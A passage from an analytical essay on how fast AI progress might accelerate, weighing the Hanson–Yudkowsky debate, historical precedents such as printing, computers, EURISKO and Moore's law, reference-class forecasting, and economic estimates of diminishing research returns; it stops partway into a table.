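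This seems to have happened partly because books taught people how to do business. The first known printed mathematics text, published in 1478, was a guide to arithmetic for young people hoping to become merchants, and hundreds of similar books followed. Ports benefited most, since their merchants had the most use for better accounts and calculations. Many of the benefits stayed near the press because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp, and carrying them about 360 kilometres added 20 percent to their price.

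But city growth can overstate the gain to Europe as a whole. Deaths outnumbered births in the cities of this period, so cities grew by attracting people from elsewhere. Some of the 60 percent may therefore be growth that other places lost. The effect was also modest when spread over time, since the city with a press in the example above grew only 0.13 percentage points a year faster than the city without one.

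### Writing, printing and computers in the growth record

Writing appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BC. Kremer estimates that world population grew by about 0.07 percent a year in both the thousand years before 3000 BC and the thousand years after. Hanson's record of growth modes has no separate mode for writing, which appeared in the middle of the farming era. After printing reached Europe, Kremer's estimates show world population growing by 0.25 percent a year in the sixteenth century, but hardly at all between 1600 and 1650. China had been printing with carved wooden blocks since at least the ninth century without runaway economic growth.

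As Garfinkel's criticism implies, the ancient figures are too poor to rule out a moderate effect of writing on growth, and writing spread so slowly that its effects could be hard to distinguish from those of cities, states and irrigation. But the figures are good enough to rule out a jump of the size Hanson describes. If writing had raised the growth rate even fiftyfold, population would have doubled about every 20 years and increased about a thousandfold in two centuries.

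Computers are the best-measured case. Dittmar notes that economists found no productivity gains from them until the mid-1990s. Growth in US output per hour then rose from about 1.5 percent a year to nearly 3 percent for roughly a decade before falling back, whereas a runaway would have kept accelerating.

However, an invention can matter a great deal without soon changing the rate of growth. Hanson suspects that organised science drove the industrial growth mode, and scientists depended on printed journals. If printing helped cause the Industrial Revolution, it contributed to a great acceleration in growth, but about three centuries later and alongside many other changes. That delay would still count against expecting AI to transform the economy within a few years. It would also make the lack of an immediate break in the growth record weak evidence about an invention's eventual importance.

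### A gain that stops at 25 percent

Yudkowsky accepts that the mouse did not start runaway improvement and says, "A computer mouse isn't recursive enough." He argues that a tool can make people much more productive without making them much better at improving the tool. He adds that the result might have been very different if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

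He illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster without changing their results. A programmer can run such a compiler on its own code. The new version runs faster but makes the same changes as the old one, so running it on itself again brings no further gain.

There is an exception if the compiler normally runs out of time before it has looked for every possible improvement. Suppose its first pass makes it 20 percent faster. The faster version does 20 percent more work in the same time. If it therefore finds 20 percent more improvements, the total gain rises to 24 percent. The next version reaches 24.8 percent. Each round adds only a fifth as much as the last, so the total never exceeds

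20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 + … = 25 percent

In this example, the reinvestment factor k is 0.2. More generally, if the first pass brings a gain of g, the total gain approaches g/(1 − g) when g is below 1 and grows without limit when g is 1 or more.

| First pass | Second pass | Third pass | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 24.8% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| 90% | 171% | 244% | 900% |
| 100% | 200% | 300% | none |

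Yudkowsky grants that it is unrealistic to assume more searching brings proportionally more improvements. A real compiler would probably find the best improvements early and stop sooner.

A loop like this can still contribute to lasting growth if people keep adding improvements from outside it. Suppose engineers add improvements worth 10 percent of a tool's original speed every year. With a k of 0.2, those improvements lead to others that raise the yearly gain to 12.5 percent. But the growth stops if the engineers stop adding improvements. Computing seems to have worked more like this than like Yudkowsky's explosion, since its tools multiplied what engineers could do but never replaced them.

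Yudkowsky thinks Engelbart overestimated k because people don't notice most of their own thinking. A writer notices the effort of retyping a page but not the mental processes that produce a good argument. Suppose Engelbart expected easier editing to make a writer 20 percent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing is mechanical. The real gain would be only 2 percent. The gain in computer design would also be smaller than expected if the difficult part is having the ideas and the computer mostly helps with writing them down.

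A secretive company would also have struggled to outpace the rest of the world by raising its own productivity. If a 50 percent gain in productivity leads to a further 10 percent and then another 1 percent, the company ends up about 1.67 times as productive as it was. That would not make up for the outside world having a thousand times as many people working on computers. And if the company produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5 percent.

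Yudkowsky expects AI to escape these limits because it could do the hidden mental work itself, and eventually much of the outside engineers' work too. He and Hanson each have an explanation for why writing, printing and the mouse didn't lead to a runaway, so we can't use that history to decide which of them is right about AI. It is a better guide to AI that helps with only part of the work. A program that writes code quickly but leaves people to choose the experiments and interpret the results has much in common with those earlier tools.

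### A program that revised its own rules

EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980, comes closer to the kind of loop Yudkowsky has in mind. It solved problems by applying rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. It also had rules for inventing and changing rules, and it could apply these rules to themselves. For example, it started with the rule about extreme cases and developed one about nearly extreme cases.

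EURISKO worked on the design of computer chips and on Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It won a Traveller championship without having played against a human before. Lenat had helped by removing bad rules along the way, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the victory. EURISKO also improved its own rules, but those improvements led to too few further ones, and the program eventually stalled.

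Yudkowsky regards EURISKO as more recursive, in an important sense, than either human beings or natural selection, because it could change even the rules it used to change itself. He attributes its failure to a lack of insight, meaning the abstract knowledge that lets people go straight to promising ideas instead of trying changes almost blindly. Lenat concluded instead that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he spent much of his later career on Cyc, a project to write such knowledge down for computers. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible.

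On either account, a program's ability to rewrite itself is not enough for a takeoff, because it may run out of something it can't produce for itself. EURISKO also makes Yudkowsky's position hard to test. If the mouse failed because it wasn't recursive enough and EURISKO failed because it wasn't clever enough, no past failure can count against him unless he says in advance how clever a program has to be, and he doesn't. Still, EURISKO was so far below human ability in most respects that its failure is weak evidence about a system that could do a skilled researcher's work.

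### Why only changes to the mind should count

Hanson asked Yudkowsky why he reserved the word "recursive" for changes to the mind. Hanson argued that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they previously had to accept. He also argued that each such innovation makes it easier to improve everything else, yet the growth rate has very rarely changed. He doubted Yudkowsky's suggestion that computers had made office workers only 10 percent more productive than they would have been with the tools of 1950, particularly at making better computer tools.

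Yudkowsky answered that office work was the wrong measure, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound. Some programmers still used decades-old text editors by choice, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse. He described causes as a tree with evolution at the root, since it produced the brain's basic design. Next come the brain's hidden processes, which produce everything people think, then the methods of science, particular pieces of knowledge, and finally practical tasks such as building a bridge. In his view, the mouse affects only the ends of the branches, unlike a change near the root, which affects everything that grows from it.

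This explains why a change to the mind might matter more than a computer mouse, but it doesn't separate AI from every earlier invention. Writing and printing spread the methods of science, which are fairly close to the root. A change's distance from the root also doesn't determine its size. A takeoff depends on how much further improvement a change leads to and how quickly, wherever in the tree the change occurs.

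It is more useful to distinguish inventions by how much of the work they can take over. Printing replaced scribes but not authors or readers, and computers replaced people who did sums but not the people who decided which sums were worth doing. People still had to do the remaining thinking, so the slow growth in their number limited how much of it got done. An AI that could do all of that thinking would remove this limit for the first time. One that could do only most of it would be another powerful tool, perhaps a much better one than printing. Calling AI "recursive" doesn't establish which kind it will be, and neither does the history of earlier tools.

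### How often technologies jump

Hanson's three storms include only changes large enough to affect the whole economy. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology to find out how often progress jumps on narrower measures. The researchers called a jump large if it equaled at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-established trend.

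Ten events met both conditions. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, an early Egyptian pyramid far taller than any earlier structure
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any ship before it
- the first and second telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
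- the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles into the air
- the first nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missiles
- a material that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier ones

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to jump, so the share for technology in general should be lower. The survey *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its writer assumes, for comparison, that a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which lowers the share to 8 percent.

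Many of the trends in the AI Impacts survey cover centuries, so neither percentage is the chance that AI will jump in the next few years. On average, each trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years, or about a 2 percent chance of one in any given 20 years. Most of the jumps came after 1800, so the rate for modern technologies may be higher, though better records also make recent jumps easier to find.

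The two AI measures in the survey showed no jump of even ten years' worth of progress. Chess programs improved smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to the method, was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend covered just two years. Printing didn't clearly produce such a jump either. Grace thinks its more obvious effect was to make book production grow faster.

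For AI, the hundred-year threshold could also exclude jumps that matter. Explosives had improved only about fourfold in a thousand years when nuclear weapons made them more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight. But if some measure of AI already doubles every year, ten years of progress multiplies it by about a thousand, and a hundred years by 10 to the power of 30. The measure could therefore rise a thousandfold overnight and still fall far short of AI Impacts' threshold for a large jump.

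Some of the ten cases suggest how an abrupt change might happen. Aeroplanes had improved gradually since 1903, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Its average speed was about four times that of the fastest ocean liner. AI research could have a similar threshold. A system that does 95 percent of a project but needs a person to step in at unpredictable moments may save little time, while a slightly more reliable one could run thousands of projects unattended. Anyone who tracked reliability would predict this, just as anyone who tracked the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the Atlantic record.

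Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Of 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 jumped at the time of at least one such change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards.

The survey also shows why extending an accelerating curve is risky. For two centuries, the size of the British navy's largest ships followed a roughly hyperbolic curve that, if extended, would have reached unlimited size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* appeared about a decade before then and was a commercial failure. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for around forty years.

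### AI as a normal technology

The fullest recent comparison of AI with earlier inventions is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish three steps: inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and people and organisations learning to use those products. They argue that even if methods improve quickly, the last step limits the effect on the economy and will probably take decades.

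People who hold this view use electricity as their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David reports in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and took about two more decades to reach half. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine drove all the machines through long shafts and belts. Owners gained little by replacing the engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, which required new buildings and new habits.

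Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to test new systems for a long time, and a more capable AI doesn't necessarily shorten the tests.

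The main reply is that a takeoff in AI ability may need very little of this diffusion. The first important user of an AI researcher is the company that built it, which can start using a new system months before anyone else. That company also has expert staff, few outside rules to satisfy and a strong motive to reorganise its work. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a company whose AI systems greatly accelerate its own research before most of the economy has had time to adapt. The resulting systems might also be easier to adopt than electric motors were, since a capable enough AI could do much of the reorganising itself.

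This reply is strong where the work takes place inside computers, but weaker where the company depends on the rest of the economy, for instance to supply chips and power stations or to show how its systems perform in hospitals and factories. Electricity is therefore a better guide to how long AI would take to transform the economy than to how long it would take to surpass human ability.

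## The view that no past case is close enough to forecast from

Economic growth, human evolution and the printing press lead to very different forecasts for AI, and Yudkowsky thinks none of them can give a reliable takeoff speed. Every past trend in technology was produced by people whose brains all work at about the same speed, so those trends needn't hold once machines do the research. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) told Hanson that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. He wrote that a forecast from similar cases needs data that come close to repeated throws of the same die, and that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer ought to be.

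Yudkowsky still accepts some forecasting, and in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), part of his debate with Hanson, he chooses the method to suit the problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first Moon rocket before its launch because they knew the laws that governed every part. Someone planning an ordinary project usually does best with an outside view, which is a forecast based on how similar projects went. When something is new and its causes differ from those of earlier cases, Yudkowsky would reason about the causes and accept only rough conclusions. For example, he would predict that progress should speed up, but not that its doubling time should halve.

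### How a reliable pattern can break

The argument has a precedent in economics. For years, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to get more jobs by accepting more inflation. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained that the pattern had failed because it came from a period when the US central bank was trying to hold inflation down, and people had formed their expectations accordingly.

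Suppose firms and workers expect prices to rise by 2 percent a year, and unemployment is 5 percent when they are right. If prices rise by 4 percent instead, wages lag behind, firms hire more people and unemployment falls to 4 percent. A government that looks only at these figures might conclude that 4 percent inflation will keep unemployment at 4 percent. But workers soon expect the higher inflation and ask for matching pay rises. Unemployment goes back to 5 percent, while inflation stays at 4 percent. Something like this happened in the United States, where unemployment was 3.5 percent and inflation 5.5 percent in 1969. By 1975, unemployment was 8.5 percent and inflation about 9 percent.

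Lucas's broader warning, the Lucas critique, is that a statistical pattern can break when its causes change. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists should start from things the policy leaves alone, such as what people want and what technology allows. Yudkowsky applies the warning to takeoff by comparing the economy's doubling time to the Phillips curve. He argues that the doubling time depends on how fast people think and how many of them there are, and that machine researchers would change both.

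Yudkowsky makes the same complaint about Hanson's model of an economy of copied human brains, which includes the number of workers but leaves out minds that are faster, larger or better designed. He thinks all three would matter more than extra workers, since no team of chimpanzees can do a human researcher's work. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean it is negligible, and that every model leaves out something important. That is true, but all three factors would make growth faster, so leaving them out would tend to make the forecast too slow.

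### Moore's law when computers do the research

Moore's law, in its popular form, holds that computing power doubles about every 18 months. In 2001 Yudkowsky met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had extended a graph of this trend far into the future. The line passed the point where $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain, and continued at the same rate until $1,000 would buy a billion times as much. Yudkowsky asked why minds with so much computing power would improve computers only as fast as people had.

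Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. He also suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers became more capable. Yudkowsky allows that Kurzweil was improvising and may have changed his mind since, but sees no reason why the two rates should match. He argues that the 18-month doubling time reflects how fast engineers work, not a fixed period of calendar time.

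If the trend depends on engineers, an equally simple extrapolation gives a very different answer. In Solomonoff's example, the researchers run on the computers they improve, so each doubling takes half as long as the last (18 months, then 9, then 4.5), and computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months.

The date itself depends on an arbitrary detail. In this version, the researchers wait for a full doubling before they move to faster computers. If they benefit from every small improvement at once, computing speed S, measured as a multiple of its starting level, follows

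dS/dt = (ln 2/18)·S²

where t is in months. The solution is S = 1/(1 − t/26), so speed becomes infinite after 26 months instead of 36.

Yudkowsky doesn't believe the date or the infinity, but he uses the calculation to show that the old curve depended on researchers thinking at a constant speed, and that faster researchers should improve chips faster than the curve. In his extreme case, a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the time between the birth of Socrates and the death of Alan Turing would take it about 21 hours. At that speed, 18 months would be 1.5 million years of thought, which is probably far more than the next generation of chips would need.

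However, engineers also have to build factories, etch silicon and wait for test results, so the gain from faster thinking depends on how much of each 18-month doubling they spend thinking.

| Share of the time that is thinking | Doubling time if thinking becomes instant |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months |
| 90% | 1.8 months |
| 99% | about 5 days |

Faster researchers might also find designs that need less waiting. So it is hard to dispute Yudkowsky's prediction that progress would speed up, provided that machines can do the engineers' thinking. But the speed-up could be anything from modest to enormous, and the past trend in chips doesn't show which.

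He also argues that a sudden rise in difficulty just as AI took over the research would be an odd coincidence. That is reasonable, but the difficulty may have been rising all along while chip companies hired more engineers to keep up. The trend may also be smooth partly because, as Yudkowsky suggests, Intel adjusted its research spending to meet the industry's expectations, which would hide how hard each step was.

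He would have liked to know how often this kind of causal reasoning has beaten a trend when the two conflicted, but couldn't think of a historical test. One such test is the forecast that population would become infinite in 2026. Demographers had noticed long before 1960 that people have fewer children as countries grow richer, and anyone who reasoned from that would have expected the trend to break. With Moore's law, the trend gave the better forecast. In the 1980s many engineers expected that light could not be used to print circuit details much smaller than a micrometre. By the late 2000s, factories were using it to print details less than a tenth of that size. These engineers understood the causes in detail, yet their forecasts were worse than those of people who simply extended the trend. In that case, though, the trend's underlying source stayed the same, since human engineers kept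 finding ways round each obstacle. Both cases fit Yudkowsky's rule, but they are too few to establish it.

### Disagreement over which cases count

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to forecast from. Yudkowsky objects in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) that everyone who forecasts AI this way seems to choose a different class and get a different answer. He calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis".

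| Forecaster | Past cases | What they suggest for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | the start of farming and of industry | the economy doubles every few weeks |
| Kurzweil in 2001 | Moore's law | computing improves at its old rate |
| An online commenter called taw | beliefs that a new world is coming | nothing happens, since all such beliefs have failed |
| Yudkowsky, if he had to play | the origin of life and the start of human design | far more change than any trend implies |

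Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterwards that the right reference class was obvious. They could cite the origin of life if one AI races ahead of everyone, the adoption of farming if the whole economy speeds up, or failed prophecies if neither happens.

Yudkowsky's favourite example of an event with no useful reference class is the first molecule that could copy itself. For about nine billion years, he writes, the universe contained nothing that improved by copying and selection. An observer with a complete record of those years could not have predicted birds by extending any trend in it. Hanson accepted this description, though he suspected that life began before the Earth existed. The example shows that a new process can break every earlier trend, but not how often that happens, because Yudkowsky picked it knowing the result and most claims that something will change everything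 have been wrong.

Choosing a reference class is a problem in ordinary forecasting too. An insurer can classify a 20-year-old sports car driver by age, by car or by both. But the insurer has records of thousands of drivers, so it can check which class best predicts accidents. People who forecast elections and coups also have to choose, and the best of them do well, partly because they find out within months whether they were right. Takeoff forecasters get no such feedback, because no AI takeoff has happened.

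Forecasters can still ask why the members of a reference class turned out as they did. Prophets were wrong about the end of the world because their methods couldn't detect what was coming, so their record is evidence about prophecy, not about what machines can do. It is a good reason to distrust someone who merely feels that a new age is near, but it has little bearing on a forecast that starts from measured progress in AI. Leo Szilard would have looked much like a prophet in 1933, when he conceived of a nuclear chain reaction nine years before Fermi's pile, and checking the physics would have been a better way to judge him than comparing him with past prophets.

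### Answers more precise than the evidence

Yudkowsky also thinks these forecasts are too exact. He doubts that anyone can know that the next growth mode will double output in, say, a month to a year. He admits that it is suspicious to argue that nobody else can know what he doesn't, but the spread in Hanson's estimates supports his doubt. Hanson fitted different formulas to nearly the same history and got estimates of the next doubling time from two weeks to four years, about a hundredfold range.

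Hanson was less certain than readers might assume from his numbers. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue, he gave that outcome a probability of a quarter to a half. Unfortunately, people quote the doubling time without this caveat.

Yudkowsky's alternative is that an AI might become superintelligent months or years after it starts to improve itself, or days or seconds after. Hardly any outcome could contradict a range that wide. He did name some results that would count against his view, such as an AI that starts far below human level, improves itself to the level of a very clever person and then gets stuck. His view is therefore testable in principle, but it offers little help to someone who needs to know whether there will be a week to react or ten years.

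### The experimental record

Hanson trusts similar cases mainly because of evidence from psychology that people who plan from the details of their own project tend to be too optimistic, and that considering more details can make them even more so. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which one group planned where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. On average, they expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had also finished it one day early.

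Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo introduced the terms "inside view" and "outside view" for this contrast in 1993. *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the subject, repeats their example of a team in Israel, including Kahneman, that was planning a school curriculum. Its members thought they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a specialist on the team how similar groups had done. The specialist recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The specialist had known the record but hadn't used it for his own estimate.

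These results are impressive, but they come from tasks much like the earlier ones. A student who has finished every essay a day early will probably do so again, because the student, the work and the temptations are the same. Yudkowsky concludes that a record of similar cases is reliable only if the new case differs from the old cases no more than the old cases differ from one another. By this rule, the farming and industrial revolutions are a poor guide to machine researchers, because both depended on human workers.

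Hanson objected to the suggestion that he used the outside view to end the argument. He wrote that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's reasons than most critics had, and that his case had never rested only on extending a series of growth rates. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually use the outside view this way but maintained that he had in one blog post, which warned readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Experiments on homework can't support that warning, because they don't show that people reason badly about causes when the causes really have changed.

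### Hanson's case for familiar concepts

Hanson thought the more important disagreement was over which concepts to trust. Any comparison ignores most features of the things it compares, he argued, and the right features depend on the question. A hammer's length and the weight of its head determine how hard it hits, but its colour and texture matter more if it is a wall decoration. He claimed that economists' concepts for growth and innovation were the right ones for AI because thousands of researchers had tested them for decades, while Yudkowsky's concepts, such as "optimization" and "recursive" improvement, had no such record.

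In *Test Near, Apply Far*, another essay from the debate, Hanson made this general advice: because new theories are easy to invent, people should test them where data are plentiful before using them where data are scarce. For example, if astronomers propose a new kind of matter to fill the empty regions of the distant universe, they should first look for it nearby. Hanson later repeated in *Vet Abstractions* that his main complaint about discussions of AI risk is their use of untested concepts. He recommends looking for examples and checking which claims hold for them.

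Yudkowsky asked which concepts, tested before humans existed, would have predicted what humans would do. Hanson conceded that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. Relying on tested concepts, as he advises, protects people from bad new theories, but it can also make them miss a change that no old theory describes. Hanson can fairly answer that people imagine such changes far more often than they happen.

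Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether a single AI, written by programmers, would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 percent. But they agreed that long-term trends are only weak evidence about the future.

Causal reasoning also relies on past cases. In Yudkowsky's example, we could predict that hemlock would kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or because it contains coniine, which stops nerves from controlling muscles. The second reason would work even for the first person ever to drink hemlock, but only because chemists have studied many similar molecules. Yudkowsky accepts this, and argues that we can predict how a new thing will behave if it consists of familiar parts in a new arrangement.

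Yudkowsky's own method is weakest when he applies it to AI. The speed of a takeoff would depend on how much a better researcher improves the next researcher, and nobody understands that as well as chemists understand how coniine behaves in the body. Yudkowsky proposes building models that explain many different growth curves at once. For instance, a model of chess programs would separate the effect of faster computers from that of the hours programmers spent on better methods, instead of extrapolating the programs' ratings over time. Such a model could predict what happens when one of the two changes, but the accuracy of its forecasts would still depend on measurements from past research.

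### What people mean by "outside view"

Part of the argument is about the term "outside view." Kokotajlo once urged forecasters to use outside views much more, but by 2021 he recommended dropping the term. It had originally meant looking up how often something happened in a set of similar cases, called a reference class, but people had begun to use it for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class.

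Kokotajlo objected that people trusted all the methods called the "outside view" because one of them had a good reputation. Experiments on essays and curricula support using records from similar projects, but they don't show that strange ideas are false or that trends continue. One person had told him that any attempt to understand an AI takeoff has to use the outside view because nobody has seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to count.

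Some readers defended the term "outside view". One thought it was clear enough if people spoke of "an" outside view and said which one, and that most people still paid too little attention to such evidence. The same reader gave an example of a loose reference class being useful. Some people were arguing that human-level AI must be close because AI had recently become as intelligent as an insect, just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain. But in 1998 Nick Bostrom had already said that AI reached insect-level intelligence in the 1970s, and Hans Moravec had made a similar claim around 1990. Experts had announced insect-level intelligence several times, which was a good reason to doubt the latest announcement.

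Kokotajlo's more specific terms make the earlier forecasts easier to judge. AI Impacts' survey of 38 technological trends is a biased reference class, and Roodman's curve extends a trend. Hanson's comparison with two past jumps in growth is closer to an analogy, which Kokotajlo describes as a reference class with lower standards, since it may use very few, loosely similar cases. If Hanson's forecast is an analogy, experiments with hundreds of Christmas shoppers do little to support it, and we need another way to tell good analogies from bad ones.

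### A test for the four comparisons

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished the similarities between two cases from the causal connections within each. She required a good analogy to have a causal connection in the source, the known case, and no known difference that removes an essential part of that connection from the target, the unknown case. Similarities alone aren't enough. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis. But these features don't by themselves produce life, and Reid didn't know about the heat and crushing pressure on Venus.

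Paul Bartha later developed a similar test. The arguer must explain how the known features of the source lead to the feature in question, and there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target. Differences between the two matter only if they affect that connection. Passing the test makes an analogy plausible enough to take seriously, but doesn't show that its conclusion is probable.

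| Past case | Cause of the change | Known difference that blocks it in AI | Conclusion that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps between growth modes | unclear | impossible to judge without the cause | another jump is possible |
| The loop between ideas and population | more people had more ideas, which supported more people | none, if machines can do research and the economy can make more of them | progress would speed up |
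| Human evolution | selection for better brains, together with culture | AI already learns from human culture, so it can't gain that advantage a second time | large gains need not take enormously more computing power |
| Printing | cheaper copies spread knowledge and skills | AI may also do the thinking that printing left to people | AI that does only part of the work will change the economy gradually |

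The ideas loop is the best basis for a forecast because it has a plausible cause that AI could restore, if no bottleneck prevents it. Hanson's growth modes are the worst because they include no cause, though his separate argument about machine labour does.

We can't infer the speed of an AI takeoff from any of the four cases, because each ran at the pace of human lives and learning, which machine researchers would not share. The Lucas critique is therefore a good objection to applying a past doubling time to AI, but a much weaker objection to applying a past cause. Yudkowsky is right that no past case is similar enough to forecast dates and rates from, but his claim is too sweeping about everything else.

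### Yudkowsky's own use of evolution

Yudkowsky himself begins his case for a fast takeoff with the evolution of human intelligence. This looks inconsistent, since natural selection and software engineering are at least as different as farming and AI.

Some of his uses of evolution are consistent with this view. He uses it to refute the claim that every further step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power. One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all minds, whether or not evolution resembles engineering in other ways. In his view, the many growth curves in history are all facts that a correct theory has to explain, rather than rival forecasts for AI.

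He goes further when he takes the rough shape of evolution's progress and asks what would happen if the mind itself supplied the effort. This applies a pattern from natural selection to AI developers, even though the causes change in just the way he warns Hanson about. In 2008 he was careful to call the gap between chimpanzees and humans only a light suggestion of a sudden jump, and wrote that it might not apply at all to an AI built by programmers. By 2013 the lack of diminishing returns in human evolution was the first reason he gave for expecting an intelligence explosion, though he acknowledged that the difficulty for engineers would almost certainly follow a different curve.

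His position is defensible as long as he draws only rough conclusions from evolution, but then Hanson can do the same with economic history. If he can cite our ancestors' brains to refute the claim that intelligence always needs exponentially more computing power, Hanson can cite the Industrial Revolution to refute the claim that the world economy never speeds up by much.

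## Whether self-improvement outruns diminishing returns

AI systems that did AI research would add to the supply of researchers, but each improvement they found would leave fewer easy ones for later. Progress would speed up or slow down depending on which effect was stronger. Yudkowsky tried to judge this from fossils, which are evidence about natural selection rather than engineering. Economists have begun to estimate it from AI research itself, and some of their estimates imply that progress would speed up, while others imply that it would slow down.

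### Eighteen times as much research

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and each later one takes longer. His best example comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, but only because companies put about 18 times as much research into each doubling. Productivity seems to have fallen even further in medicine, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

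Thorstad grants that machines would have one advantage over people, who have to learn more and more before they can contribute to a field. But he argues that machines would still face the main difficulty, because any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first and leaves the harder ones for later. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement, so he expects the rounds to slow down.

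Even the chip figures, Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns, are compatible with hyperbolic growth. Density doubled between 21 and 22 times in those years, so an 18-fold rise in research means that each doubling took only about 14 percent more research than the one before. Suppose that programs running on the chips did all the research, and that doubling the density doubled the speed at which they did it. Each doubling would then take about 57 percent as long as the last. After 21 doublings, the next one would need about 17 times as much research as the first, but the programs would be doing research about two million times as fast.

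The supposition is the weak part of this reply, because chip research also needs factories and test results, which more programs can't supply by themselves. But this objection is about bottlenecks, and it would apply even if ideas never became harder to find.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total mental work that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. Much of that growth comes from buying more chips, however. Each year, the largest training runs have used about 4.5 times as much computing power as the year before. These estimates are good evidence that there could soon be a great many machine researchers, but they don't show that those researchers could keep speeding up progress once the supply of chips stopped growing.

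Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises how philosophers have defended the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He wrote that a fairly small difference in ability seems to have determined whether someone designed a computer or nothing of importance. Thorstad answers that this is one case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what Turing did.

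Bostrom's argument has a similar gap. He expresses the speed of improvement as the amount of skilled design effort divided by the difficulty of each further improvement. His examples show that the difficulty might fall for a while. For instance, engineers who had just copied a human brain into a computer could probably simplify the copy to make it run faster. Thorstad accepts this but sees no reason to think such gains would continue for long. Settling the argument would require measuring the returns to research, which neither philosopher did.

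### A condition for acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out what researchers would have to measure. They describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems add to research effort, which produces better algorithms. They define the efficiency of algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a system to a given level. Matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took about 700 times less computing power in 2026 than training the original did.

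The question is whether this loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, which is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. According to the model, it does if

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 percent change in one input. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They treat the index as a logarithm, so it makes sense to measure changes in it in points instead of percentages.

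| Term | Estimate | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
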